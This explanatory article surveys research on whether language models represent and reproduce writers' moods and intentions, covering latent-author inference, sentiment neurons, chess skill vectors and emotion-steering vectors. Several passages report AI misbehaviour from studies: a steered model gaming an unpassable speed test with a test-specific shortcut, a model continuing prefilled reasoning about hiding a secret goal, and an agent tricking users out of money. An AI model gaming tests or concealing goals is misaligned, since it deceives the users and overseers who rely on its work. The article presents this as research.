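# Whether language models reproduce the moods and intentions of their training texts, and how prompts bring them out

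## Next-word training, and what "mood" and "intention" mean here

A large language model is a neural network, a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these networks. The networks learn mostly from text people wrote, including novels, news reports, forum arguments and product reviews. Some of the writers were annoyed, bored or trying to sell something, and the text a model produces often reads as though its writer were too. Researchers disagree about how to interpret this resemblance, partly because they disagree about the evidence and partly because "mood" and "intention" each cover several things that can occur separately.

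### Tokens and prediction

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or emojis. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gives the rule of thumb that one token in English is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word.

Mathematically, the model is a conditional probability distribution. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write it as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of each possible next token given the n tokens before it. During training, the network computes these probabilities for a stretch of real text, and an algorithm compares them with the token that actually came next. The algorithm then adjusts the network's numbers slightly to make the real token more probable, and repeats this process trillions of times.

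Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, points out that training supplies only documents, with no direct evidence of what their writers thought or felt. Whatever a model learns about moods and intentions comes from the traces they leave in word choice and in what tends to follow what.

The system writes new text by sampling. It draws one token at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate a consequence with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chat model to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, because no object was fixed at the start. A model that first writes hidden notes to itself can fix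 one, and many current models do write such notes. Similarly, a mood or plan that seems in hindsight to have been there since the opening line may not have been.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains to readers from psychology how a network processes text. At every token position, each of the network's several dozen layers produces an internal state, which can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. This state is a list of numbers called an activation. Researchers can record and overwrite activations, so they can study what a model has registered about a text separately from what it writes.

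### From base model to assistant

Pretraining is the first and largest training stage, in which a network learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The result is a base model, which continues documents. Given only a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

Many developers add midtraining, a shorter stage of the same prediction task on selected documents. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more probable. Pretraining uses far more text than the later stages. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 8 trillion tokens of pretraining and 37.5 billion of post-training for SmolLM3, an open model. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens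 of pretraining and 100 billion of midtraining for the open model of the same name. Token counts are a poor guide to influence, though, because a small amount of text about how to answer can change every answer.

Training sets in 2026 also include synthetic text, which is generated by programs rather than written by people. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six open models, with a pretraining collection of 22 trillion tokens for the mid-sized ones. About 10 trillion of the team's pretraining tokens are synthetic. So some of the moods in a modern training set don't come from a human author, and some of the cheerfulness comes from earlier chatbots.

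After training, the main way to influence a model is through the prompt, which is all the text it receives before it writes. In a chat system, this usually includes a system prompt, which developers put before the user's message to set a role or lay down rules. For example, a system prompt in an OpenAI developer guide casts the model as an assistant who turns corporate jargon into plain English. Changing the prompt changes which continuations are probable, and researchers call this conditioning. Conditioning can change a model's behavior a surprising amount without any post-training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an early method in which developers showed a base model fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant and then let it continue a fifteenth.

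### One sentence, three writers

An invented example shows what conditioning does to mood. Suppose that three texts all open with "The landlord called again today."

| Text | A likely continuation | Mood | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | "THIRD time this week. No heating since Monday and he wants to discuss the RENT. Can I legally withhold it?" | Angry | To get advice, and some allies |
| Diary entry | "I let it ring. I suppose I'll pay him on Friday, like always." | Resigned | To set the day down |
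| Comic monologue | "He rings more than my mother does. He's also more interested in whether I'm working." | Mock exasperation | To get a laugh |

The shared sentence is close to neutral, apart from a little weariness in "again". The continuations differ because of the material around it, such as a thread title, a date at the top of a page, or a note that the speaker walks on to applause. A good predictor gives more probability to capitals and a question about the law after the thread title, and to short, flat sentences after the date. In effect, it infers what kind of person is likely to have written the text, and probability theory can state this inference exactly.

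With no surrounding material, a base model might produce any of the three texts, and random sampling settles early which one it will be. Once the model has produced "THIRD" in capitals, the forum post is by far the most likely document, and the later tokens fit it. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to improvised theatre, where a performer starts without a fixed part and each line narrows down who the character can be.

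In the comic monologue, the person on stage complains, but the writer may have been in a good mood while writing it. "The mood of the text" could refer to either person's mood, and a model has to allow for both to predict the routine well.

### Displayed, represented and felt mood

Displayed mood is the tone that a reader finds in the output, and readers can rate it. Represented mood is an internal state of the network that tracks an emotion, whether or not the output expresses it. Researchers can measure it by recording activations. Felt mood is conscious experience of the emotion. There is no accepted test for felt mood, and the experiments on displayed and represented mood do not provide one.

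Suppose the tenant is a character in a novel who has just learned that the landlord has sold her furniture. She writes to him, "Thank you for letting me know. I'll come by on Monday." The message is calm, so a model that used only its literal meaning would predict a quiet Monday. To predict the next page well, the network needs some internal trace of the fury that the plot implies but her words don't show. The tenant is fictional and feels no anger, and the network's success at predicting her doesn't settle whether the network feels anything.

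Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, produced a split of this kind in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic. They looked for emotion vectors, which are directions in the model's activation space that each correspond to one emotion concept. To find the vector for "desperate", they had the model write stories about desperate characters, averaged the activations over those stories, and subtracted the average across emotions. They could then add the vector to the model's activations while it worked on something else, a technique called steering.

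In one of their tasks, the model had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers and passes a speed test too strict for any honest solution. Python's own summing function needed about 0.0005 seconds for the longest list, and the limit was 0.0001. But the numbers in every test list were evenly spaced, so a formula that works only on such lists would pass. Without steering, the model took this shortcut in 30% of runs. It did so in every run with the "desperate" vector added and in none with the vector subtracted. Its written reasoning showed no clear sign of desperation. Steering away from "calm" also raised the rate to 100%, but there the state was visible in the text, which had capitals, broken-off sentences and a small celebration at the end.

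The two interventions had the same effect on behaviour but quite different effects on tone. The experiment shows that a represented emotion can affect behaviour without being visible in the tone. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers induced the state themselves. The researchers call such patterns "functional emotions" and stress that the term does not imply subjective experience.

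The gap between what a network represents and what it writes also appears outside emotion. Laubrock asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether a person or an AI had written each of a set of German texts. Simple classifiers that read the models' activations separated the human texts from the AI texts well, but the models' own answers separated them poorly and often ranked them in the wrong order.

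In ordinary English, a mood also lasts for at least a few hours, but the emotion vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the current words. During a story, for example, they track the character's emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a steadier signal of a speaker's emotional state and did not find a convincing one. They leave open the possibility that the network could recover such a state from earlier tokens when needed.

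### Stated, simulated and enacted intention

Andreas borrows a scheme from the philosopher Michael Bratman. An agent forms intentions from its beliefs about the world and its desires for how the world should be, and these intentions lead to actions, including speech and writing. The scheme is close to common sense when applied to people, but with a language model it is often unclear which agent is supposed to have the intention.

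A stated intention is an aim that a text declares, such as "I want my deposit back." A simulated intention is an aim that fits the model's continuation of a text, whether or not it is declared. Marks and colleagues give a passage completed by the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior post that he has been seeking himself. He writes her a lukewarm reference. Continuing such a story plausibly requires some model of what David wants, but it doesn't require the network to want Linda to fail.

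An enacted intention is an aim that a model pursues by acting. A model with access to email might try to recover a deposit by writing to the landlord, waiting, writing again, and then filing a complaint. It makes little difference to the landlord whether the model "really" wants the deposit. Shanahan and colleagues hold that a chat model only ever plays roles, but they also point out that a user whom an agent has tricked into sending real money gains little from learning that the agent was playing a role.

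A model can also show some of these levels without the others. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, with words about taking care not to reveal a secret goal, and let the model continue. It named the goal as making paperclips, a common goal of runaway machines in writing about AI risk, and planned to keep it hidden. Then it gave the user an ordinary answer. The model stated an aim, and the scheming in its reasoning was consistent with that aim, but it did nothing to further it. The researchers think it extremely implausible that any part of post-training rewarded such a goal, and suggest that the model drew on what AIs with secrets want in the stories it was trained on.

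### Three candidate answers

What, then, is a model doing when its output sounds angry or purposeful?

A language model may be copying surface wording. Angry words occur near other angry words, and a system that had learned only this would produce a lot of convincingly angry text. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) gives this idea some support. The study averaged static word vectors, which represent a word with the same list of numbers in every sentence, over short stories. The averages were enough to identify a story's emotion, even when the story avoided naming it. One story from the Claude study describes a desperate man who faces arrest and has lost his job, and whose wife has left him. The word "desperate" never appears, but many words that usually occur near it do. The word-vector result weakens the argument that a network must understand an emotion if the emotion can be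 identified from its activations. It does not affect the steering results, in which changing the activations changed what the model did.

A second possibility is that models simulate authors and characters. On this view, the mood belongs to whoever is speaking in the text, and it should change when the speaker changes, even if the vocabulary stays much the same. Shanahan and colleagues hold a strong version of this view, in which a chat model is "role-play all the way down" and the underlying network has no beliefs or goals of its own. They were writing about base models, and said it was unclear how far the view applies after reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues extend it to post-trained systems, treating the Assistant, the persona that answers users, as one more character.

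Alternatively, models may have acquired lasting dispositions of their own, which persist across prompts and shape behaviour whichever speaker the model is portraying. Marks and colleagues do not rule this out, and Anthropic's short version of their essay raises the question of whether post-training also gives models goals beyond producing plausible text. The evidence on emotion does not yet establish such dispositions. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) describes the strongest evidence as concerning emotion concepts, "not complete artificial emotions".

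More than one of these answers could be right, for different behaviours or different stages of training. Simulation and lasting disposition are the hardest to tell apart. If post-training makes the Assistant patient in every conversation, its patience fits both accounts. Their predictions differ when the same network writes something other than the Assistant's words, such as a stranger's diary or the user's half of a chat. If the patience belongs to the Assistant character rather than to the network, it should be mostly missing from that text.

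## Why predicting text rewards working out who wrote it

Because of the way training scores predictions, a network continuing the landlord texts will score better if it takes account of who is likely to be writing. A small calculation shows the size of the gain.

### What a cue about mood is worth

After each prediction, the training algorithm computes a penalty called the loss. It equals −log₂ P bits, where P is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The loss is one bit when P is 1/2 and ten bits when P is 1/1,024. Training lowers the average loss, which is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often each token follows a given text.

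How often a word follows depends on who is writing. If a text could have come from any of several authors, probability theory gives

P(next word | text) = Σₐ P(a | text) × P(next word | a, text)

The formula sums over the possible authors, a. For each one, it multiplies the probability that they wrote the text so far by the probability that they would write the word next. An "author" here can be a particular person or a type of person, such as an angry customer or a bored lawyer. The text rarely names the type, so a model has to infer it. The writer it infers is called a latent author.

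Suppose that a hotel review has reached the words "The breakfast was". An angry guest continues with "terrible" with probability 0.20. A content guest does so with probability 0.02, since even content guests get bad eggs. If the two are equally likely, the best prediction is

0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.11

Now suppose the review began with a demand for a refund, and that such demands are nine times as common in angry reviews as in content ones. Anger is now 90% likely, and the best prediction becomes

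0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.182

If "terrible" does come next, a network that ignored the demand incurs 3.18 bits of loss and a network that used it incurs 2.46, a saving of 0.73 bits. But even angry guests usually write something else, and in those cases the network that used the cue does slightly worse, by 0.12 bits, because it took probability away from the other words. Weighting the two outcomes by how often they occur after such a cue gives the average saving:

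0.182 × 0.73 − 0.818 × 0.12 ≈ 0.03 bits

This is a small gain for a single word. The calculation groups together all words other than "terrible", so it leaves out any help the guest's anger gives in predicting "manager", "never" or the exclamation marks. Mood also affects words throughout a review, and a training set contains many reviews. Training tends to pick up small gains that recur in the same direction.

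However, training rewards a network for inferring a writer's trait only to the extent that the trait affects the words. If a miserable accountant writes tax instructions that read like anyone else's, detecting the misery would not improve the network's predictions.

The formula also doesn't determine how a network arrives at its prediction. A network could get to 0.182 by learning that "refund" tends to precede "terrible", without any internal quantity that represents anger. That works for one pair of words, but if a thousand cues each affect the probabilities of a thousand later words, there are a million pairs to learn. If all the cues instead feed a single estimate of the writer's mood, and that estimate adjusts the probabilities of all the later words, there are only two thousand connections. Representing the author is therefore useful in a network of limited size, but only experiments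 can show whether a network does it.

### Models of agents, in a narrow sense

Andreas makes the general case with Bratman's scheme, in which beliefs and desires lead to intentions, and intentions lead to words. Inferring some of these beliefs, desires and intentions would help a network predict the words.

Andreas claims that the language models of 2022, when predicting text, sometimes form approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the person who wrote it, or of people it mentions. He also claims that these representations affect what the model writes next, much as a person's intentions affect what that person writes. He does not claim that the model as a whole is an agent with intentions. He notes that his scheme leaves out some influences on real text, including emotion, so applying it to mood would mean extending it.

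Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. Some of its contributors believe one set of statements, A, some believe another set, B, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one author and lists ten statements. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles that weren't labelled by author.

The encyclopedia contradicts itself, but most of the articles the network generated did not mix the two sets. About a third fitted an A author, a third fitted a B author, and the rest fitted only someone who believed everything. A simple classifier identified the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state partway through an article. When Andreas started the network in the average state for A articles, it wrote like an A author 89% of the time.

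The experiment shows that a network can learn to track authors without any labels. But the test was about as favourable as one could design, because its three types of author were equally common and differed only in their beliefs. Andreas points out that inferring hidden variables without labels is generally difficult and often produces the wrong ones.

Language models in 2022 made odd mistakes. Andreas gave a version of GPT-3 the sentence "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died." The model repeated the sentence and then explained that grilled cheese was the mother's favourite food, that she always made it for the narrator in childhood, and that after her death the narrator could not bring themselves to eat it. Nobody could believe all of this at once, but every sentence has the mood of someone grieving. Mood may be easier to keep consistent than a set of beliefs, because a writer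 can stay mournful without remembering the details of the story.

The same model did better with a character called Pat, who watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt made Pat a physicist, Pat predicted that the two would fall at the same rate. When the prompt said Pat had never seen the demonstration, Pat predicted that the ball would land first, and the model added that this was wrong. To write the second version, the model had to distinguish Pat's belief from the narrator's.

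In the base model's story about two former colleagues, David also knows something Linda doesn't, which is that he wants the same job. Marks and colleagues argue that completing the story requires modeling both characters and the implied author. A single passage can illustrate that claim but not establish it, because jealous colleagues are common in fiction and a model could have learned the plot as a pattern.

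Experiments that change a model's internal state are stronger evidence. Andreas describes one on models trained on simple laboratory instructions. Researchers edited the models' internal representation of a beaker to mark it as empty, and the models then never produced an instruction to pour it out. His evidence about desires comes from questions that people often answer wrongly on the internet. Attributing the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from roughly 38% to 58%. Andreas says all these results cover only narrow parts of what an agent believes and wants.

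### Reviews and chess games

The best-known early evidence is about attitude. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews one byte (roughly one character in English) at a time. The training data did not include the star ratings.

The researchers then used the network's internal state to sort film reviews into positive and negative. A threshold on just one of the network's 4,096 units sorted 92.3% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% for all the units together. That unit became known as the sentiment neuron.

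The accuracy alone doesn't show that the network represented an attitude. A conventional classifier that learned from short sequences of words in labelled examples got 91.9% on the same reviews. But Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit's value while the network wrote. At one extreme it produced praise, such as "Best hammock ever!", and at the other it produced complaints, such as "A waste of time and money." Some of the complaints still included kind words, which the researchers suggest may be because the training set had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

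The researchers did not know why the network had stored sentiment in such a compact form. They guessed that knowing the sentiment helps predict a review, which is the argument from the loss applied to reviews. They also thought it unrealistic to expect a network trained on novels to learn the exact sentiment of a product review. If they were right, what a network learns about authors depends on which differences between authors help predict its training texts.

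The unit could still be described as tracking positive and negative words. This kind of description is harder to apply to chess, because strong and weak players write their moves in the same notation. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small language models to predict the next character in the text of 16 million games from the website Lichess. The training text contained only the moves, without the players' Elo ratings, which measure chess skill.

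Karvonen tested whether the larger model's activations nevertheless contained information about how good the players were. A linear classifier used the activations from the middle of a game to predict whether a player was rated below 1,550 or above 2,050, and it was right 90.5% of the time. The same method reached 69.3% on an untrained network with random weights, so some of the information is easy to extract from the moves themselves, but training added a good deal.

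Karvonen then made a "skill vector" by averaging the model's activations over 2,000 games between strong players and subtracting the average over 2,000 games between weak ones. Adding or subtracting this vector changed how often the model beat the weakest setting of Stockfish, a chess program.

| Start of the game | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal board | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
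| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

In the second row, the model played badly after 20 random moves, but adding the skill vector multiplied its win rate by 2.6, so it was capable of better chess than it had been producing. One explanation Karvonen offers is that a game with a nonsensical opening looks like a game between weak players, so the model predicts the moves weak players would make. The training loss rewards this, because a model that always predicted good moves would be a poor predictor of most people's chess.

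Skill is not a mood, and a model that learns only chess has very little else to learn about the players. But skill can be measured objectively, so the effect of the intervention shows up in wins and losses rather than in a reader's impression of tone.

### Naming the author of a single text

Both of these experiments used small networks and one kind of text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested how much the strongest current models can work out about a writer. They gave each model a single text and asked it to name the person who wrote it. The models had no web access, list of candidates or writing samples to compare.

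One set of texts was 15,136 reviews of papers submitted to ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2020. The 3,342 reviewers were anonymous, and the conference had never published the reviews, so a model could not have memorised who wrote which. One of the researchers, a former programme co-chair of the conference, ran this part of the study himself so that his colleagues would not see the reviews. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews.

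The researchers also collected Reddit comments posted after Fable 5.2's training data ended. The model gave the right username for 31% of them. The figure was 69% for users who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the previous year, and about 2% for users who had not posted there.

These differences suggest that the model recognises people whose writing was in its training data. Desai and colleagues checked this by giving models only a name and asking them to rate how familiar they were with the person. Claude Opus 5.5 identified who wrote 92% of the stories by writers it rated very familiar, but under 2% of the texts by writers it rated completely unfamiliar.

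Recognizing authors depends a lot on what they write about. Fable 5.2 named 80% of the journal reviewers who cited their own work in their reviews, but only 17% of those who didn't. One reviewer for *Nature Sustainability* stated their field, writing "I am primarily a wellbeing researcher".

Subject matter isn't the only clue to who wrote a text, though. The researchers took 34 recent papers on language processing and asked Opus 5.5 to name two people who work on each paper's problem. Given five keywords, it named an actual author for 12% of the papers, and given the title and abstract, 53%. When it was given the full text and asked who wrote it, it was right for 76%. Style doesn't explain all of the extra 23 points, because the full text also contains references and technical details.

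### Does the same inference shape ordinary prediction?

Naming an author on request is a different task from predicting the author's next word. The study used post-trained assistants and instructed them to list their observations and weigh the evidence before naming an author. A network predicting the next token of a Reddit comment can't write out an analysis first.

More reasoning helped Fable 5.2 identify authors it knew less well. On accounts it rated as only a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest. On very familiar accounts, accuracy barely changed, from 88% to 89%. So the model seems to need little reasoning to recognize a familiar author, and the information it uses to do so could in principle affect ordinary prediction. It may identify a less familiar author only when it reasons about who wrote the text.

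A network may also learn to name authors without using that knowledge to predict the rest of the text. Letters, reviews and articles often end with the writer's name, so training rewards a network for recognising the writer at the signature, even if it didn't use that knowledge in the body. Leaving the information unused would be odd, since using it would lower the loss, but training doesn't guarantee that a network uses everything it could.

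An imitation test in the same study gives some evidence that the knowledge Opus 5.5 uses to identify a text's author also helps it imitate that author. The model wrote comments in the style of 565 Reddit users, given only each username and the name of the forum, and then tried to identify the user each comment imitated. Among users it rated as familiar, it succeeded 45% of the time for those it had recognised from their real comments and 4% of the time for those it had not.

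But the prompt supplied the username, and the same model wrote and judged the imitations, so it may have picked up on features that a human reader would not associate with the person. In ordinary prediction, the model usually isn't given a name. It would have to form some representation of the author from the text so far and use it to predict the next word. The sentiment and chess experiments intervened on such representations in small networks. Desai and colleagues studied much larger models, but through interfaces that don't expose their activations. A direct test would remove a model's representation of an author and measure how much worse the model became at predicting that author's words.

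Inferring a writer's mood is in one respect easier than identifying the writer, because the network doesn't have to pick out one person from millions. But naming the author doesn't show that a model has also registered the author's mood, since citations and research topics reveal very little about whether a reviewer was annoyed. The study shows how much models can infer about a writer from a single text, but it is only indirect evidence that they use the writer's mood when they predict the next word.

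### Form without intent

Some linguists think it is a mistake to describe any of this as inferring intentions. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define the form of language as its observable part, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to convey. To understand an expression, in their view, is to recover the intent. They argue that a system trained on text alone cannot learn this relation, because intents are about things outside language and a text collection contains only expressions.

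In their best-known illustration, two people, A and B, are on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting what B will say. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. It handles small talk easily. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus has no idea what a coconut is, but it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that sort of thing. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus can't help.

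Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which produced the line "You're not going to get away with this!" The line would suit a confrontation, but it sounds more like a threat to a villain than advice for someone facing a bear with sticks.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) applies the argument to text that models generate, saying that such text is "not grounded in communicative intent" and that its coherence is "in the eye of the beholder". Readers automatically picture who wrote a text and what that person was trying to say, even when no such person exists. The paper also says that controlling the style of a model's output does not give that output an intent. On that view, forcing the sentiment neuron to its negative extreme produces text that reads like a complaint but has no one's intent behind it.

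Andreas agrees that his encyclopedia network is "clearly not" an agent that means something by its articles, because the articles don't even express one consistent set of beliefs. But he argues that the people who wrote the training texts did have intentions, and that these affected the words enough for a predictor to benefit from inferring them. These writers can disagree with one another, as long as most individual documents come from someone with a reasonably consistent point of view.

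So the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bender and Koller call it "hopeless" to reconstruct communicative intents from form alone, but they also say that what the octopus learned is a reflection of A's and B's intents, and that models learn "some reflection of meaning". Andreas claims only that models have approximate and partial representations. The two sides differ mostly over how much such a reflection can do, which is partly an empirical question.

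The evidence so far has gone against the sceptics' predictions. According to the LessWrong discussion of *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay about this dispute, Bender and Koller's paper claimed that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". The chess experiment also counts against the parrots paper's claim that generated text is not grounded in any model of the world. A classifier could read the contents of each square from the larger model's activations with 99.6% accuracy, although the model had been trained only on lists of moves. When Karvonen erased a piece from this internal board, 92% of the model's moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 40.5% without the edit. Chess is an easy test case, though, because the moves determine the position completely, whereas a hotel review leaves out most of what happened at the hotel.

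Bender and Koller's point about reference is harder to test this way. The encyclopedia network can tell A authors from B authors without access to cats or elephants. The sentiment neuron separates two kinds of review, but only the researchers knew that one kind came from people with broken products. These results show that a network can recover and use differences between authors, but not that it connects those differences to anything outside the text.

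How much this matters depends on what meaning is. *LLMs are not just statistical pattern matchers* (2025) summarises a reply by Steve Piantadosi and Felix Hill, who hold that much of a word's meaning comes from its relations to other words. "Justice" doesn't refer to any object, and the meaning of "postage stamp" depends heavily on its relations to "letter", "payment" and "delivery". Words for moods seem to get only part of their meaning this way. Text contains plenty of information about how "anger" relates to insults, apologies and slammed doors, but the word also names a feeling, and reading about a feeling is not the same as having it.

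Philosophers still disagree about whether learning to predict text limits what a model can understand. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, argue that neither predicting the next token nor being a "stochastic parrot", on any plausible reading, implies a fundamental limit. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the main positions partly by whether they concern base models or chatbots trained on feedback. The distinction matters because Bender and Koller restrict their argument to systems that learn only by predicting text, and allow that other kinds of data could supply some meaning. Their argument therefore applies most directly to base models.

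Bender and Koller's argument also leaves much room for displayed mood. In their story, the octopus can keep up a friendly conversation until someone needs help building a catapult. They deny that any intent lies behind the friendliness. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further and argue that a model's sentences have no literal meaning, because literal meaning requires certain intentions that models cannot plausibly have. If they are right, a model that writes "I want my deposit back" has not stated an intention, though it may still go on to act as if it had.

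## How a mood is represented inside the network

The networks behind the sentiment neuron and the chess skill vector were small, and each was trained on only one kind of text. Researchers have since looked for similar internal quantities in general-purpose language models, first for a single scale from negative to positive and then for separate emotions. In the most detailed study, Sofroniew and colleagues made Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheat more often on a speed test by adding a "desperate" vector to its activations. Much of their paper examines what activates such vectors in the unmodified model.

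### From one scale to several emotions

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found that in a range of models a single direction in activation space captures most of the difference between positive and negative text. They tested the direction's importance by ablation, which removes the part of each activation that lies along it. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024) reports that ablation cut accuracy at classifying film-review sentences from 100% to 62%, where guessing gives 50%.

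Ablating the direction only at commas cut accuracy to 82%, which accounts for almost half of the total loss in accuracy. Commas have no tone of their own, so the network seems to collect the tone of the preceding words at punctuation marks and names, and to use it from there.

One direction may not be enough to represent a mood, though. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the direction researchers find for a concept can vary with their data and how they train the classifier. The paper therefore explores whether the way people use a sentence also affects how a network represents its sentiment.

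In *The Inner Sentiments of a Thought*, Gagne and Dayan (2023) tested how well a network's activations predict the tone of a sentence before it ends. They recorded GPT-2's activations on two million sentences from Reddit and trained small models to predict, at every token, the range of scores the finished sentence might get for positivity, determination, admiration, annoyance and anxiety. Other language models, trained to imitate human raters, supplied the scores. On a million new sentences, the predictions of positive and negative tone were well calibrated. About 10% of scores fell below the predicted 10th percentile, for example, and the gaps between predicted and observed percentages stayed under one percentage point.

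The forecasts also changed in sensible places. "I am so" widened the range, since the judgement that follows could be positive or negative. "But" often reversed the forecast, and after "Some days are really hard, but" the expected determination rose. We would expect something like this running estimate in a network that benefits from estimating the writer's mood. But the forecasts came from separate models, so they show only that GPT-2's activations contain the information, not that GPT-2 uses it.

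Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, studied emotions as categories rather than scales. They collected about 400,000 Reddit-style remarks, many of which a language model had rewritten or invented, and used the same model to label each one as neutral or as one of six emotions. They then used small classifiers to predict the label from the activation at a remark's last token. Before the first layer, the classifiers did no better than chance, about 14%. Their accuracy reached 78% halfway through LLaMA 3.2-3B and 80% three-quarters of the way through Qwen3-4B. It dipped slightly by the final layer, perhaps because that layer is more specialized for choosing the next token.

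Small models represent emotions that they cannot reliably name. In the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the classifier identified the emotion correctly for 72% of remarks, but the model itself named it correctly for only 51%. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the gap was two percentage points.

### How to make an emotion vector

Sofroniew and colleagues started with 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word and each of 100 topics, they had Claude write twelve short stories about a character who feels that emotion, 205,200 in all. One topic is a tenant who receives an eviction notice, so the tenant is terrified in twelve of the stories and amused in another twelve. They told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the feeling through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue and circumstances.

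The researchers then ran the model over the stories and recorded its activations, mostly using a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. In each story they averaged the activations from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If mₑ is the average over all the stories for emotion e, the first version of the vector is

vₑ = mₑ − (1/171) Σₖ mₖ

The sum runs over all 171 emotions. Every emotion has stories on the same 100 topics, so the subtraction removes most of what the topics contribute, including the eviction notices.

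Things unrelated to emotion can still affect the result. To reduce this, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and computed their principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. They took as many of these directions, u₁, u₂ and so on, as they needed to account for half of the variation, and removed them from every emotion vector:

v̂ₑ = vₑ − Σᵢ (uᵢ · vₑ) uᵢ

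An invented example with two numbers per activation shows the arithmetic. Suppose there are only three emotions, with average activations of (6, 2) for fear, (2, 2) for calm and (1, 5) for joy. The mean of the three is (3, 3), and subtracting it from the fear average gives a fear vector of (3, −1). If activations on neutral dialogues vary only in their second number, the cleanup sets the fear vector's second number to zero, leaving (3, 0).

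Researchers can use the vector in two ways. To measure fear at some token, they project the token's activation onto the vector. An activation of (5, 4) has a fear reading of 5. To steer the model, they change the activation h to

h′ = h + s × N × v̂ₑ / ‖v̂ₑ‖

Here ‖v̂ₑ‖ is the length of the vector, N is the average length of activations at that layer, and s is the steering strength. With N = 10 and s = 0.1, steering towards fear changes (5, 4) to (6, 4). Real activations contain many more numbers, such as 4,608 in Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google.

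The vectors, which were produced from stories, also activated strongly on passages that illustrate the corresponding emotion in a large collection of other documents. They directly affect word choice as well. The "sad" vector raises the probability of "grief", "tears" and "lonely", and the "desperate" vector raises that of "urgent" and "bankrupt".

The method's obvious weakness is that Claude wrote the stories. A jealousy vector therefore reflects how Claude portrays jealousy on request, which may be more stereotyped than jealousy in a diary or a court transcript. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* by making vectors for eight emotions from Reddit comments written by people. They used two small Qwen models. A classifier given only a tweet's readings on the eight vectors could tell positive tweets from negative ones 89% of the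 time in the smaller model and 91% in the larger. So the method also works on human writing, although telling positive from negative is much easier than telling "resentful" from "bitter".

### The arrangement of the emotions

Psychologists often describe emotions by valence, how pleasant they are, and arousal, how intense they are. Joy and contentment, for example, differ mainly in arousal. To see whether the model's 171 vectors are arranged similarly, Sofroniew and colleagues computed the vectors' principal components. The first accounts for about 27% of the variation among the vectors and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounts for about 14% and separates serene or reflective states from angry or playful ones.

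Forty-five of the emotions also appear in a set of human ratings from 1977. For these emotions, position on the first component correlates with the human ratings for pleasure at r = 0.81, and position on the second correlates with those for arousal at r = 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers did not find this especially surprising, and said that even a simple word-embedding model might give similar results.

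Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, checked both the result and the suspicion. He had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories to the same design and ran them through the base version of Gemma 2 27B. He also averaged Gemma's input vectors for the words in each story without running any of the network's layers. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) repeats the analysis on two smaller open models.

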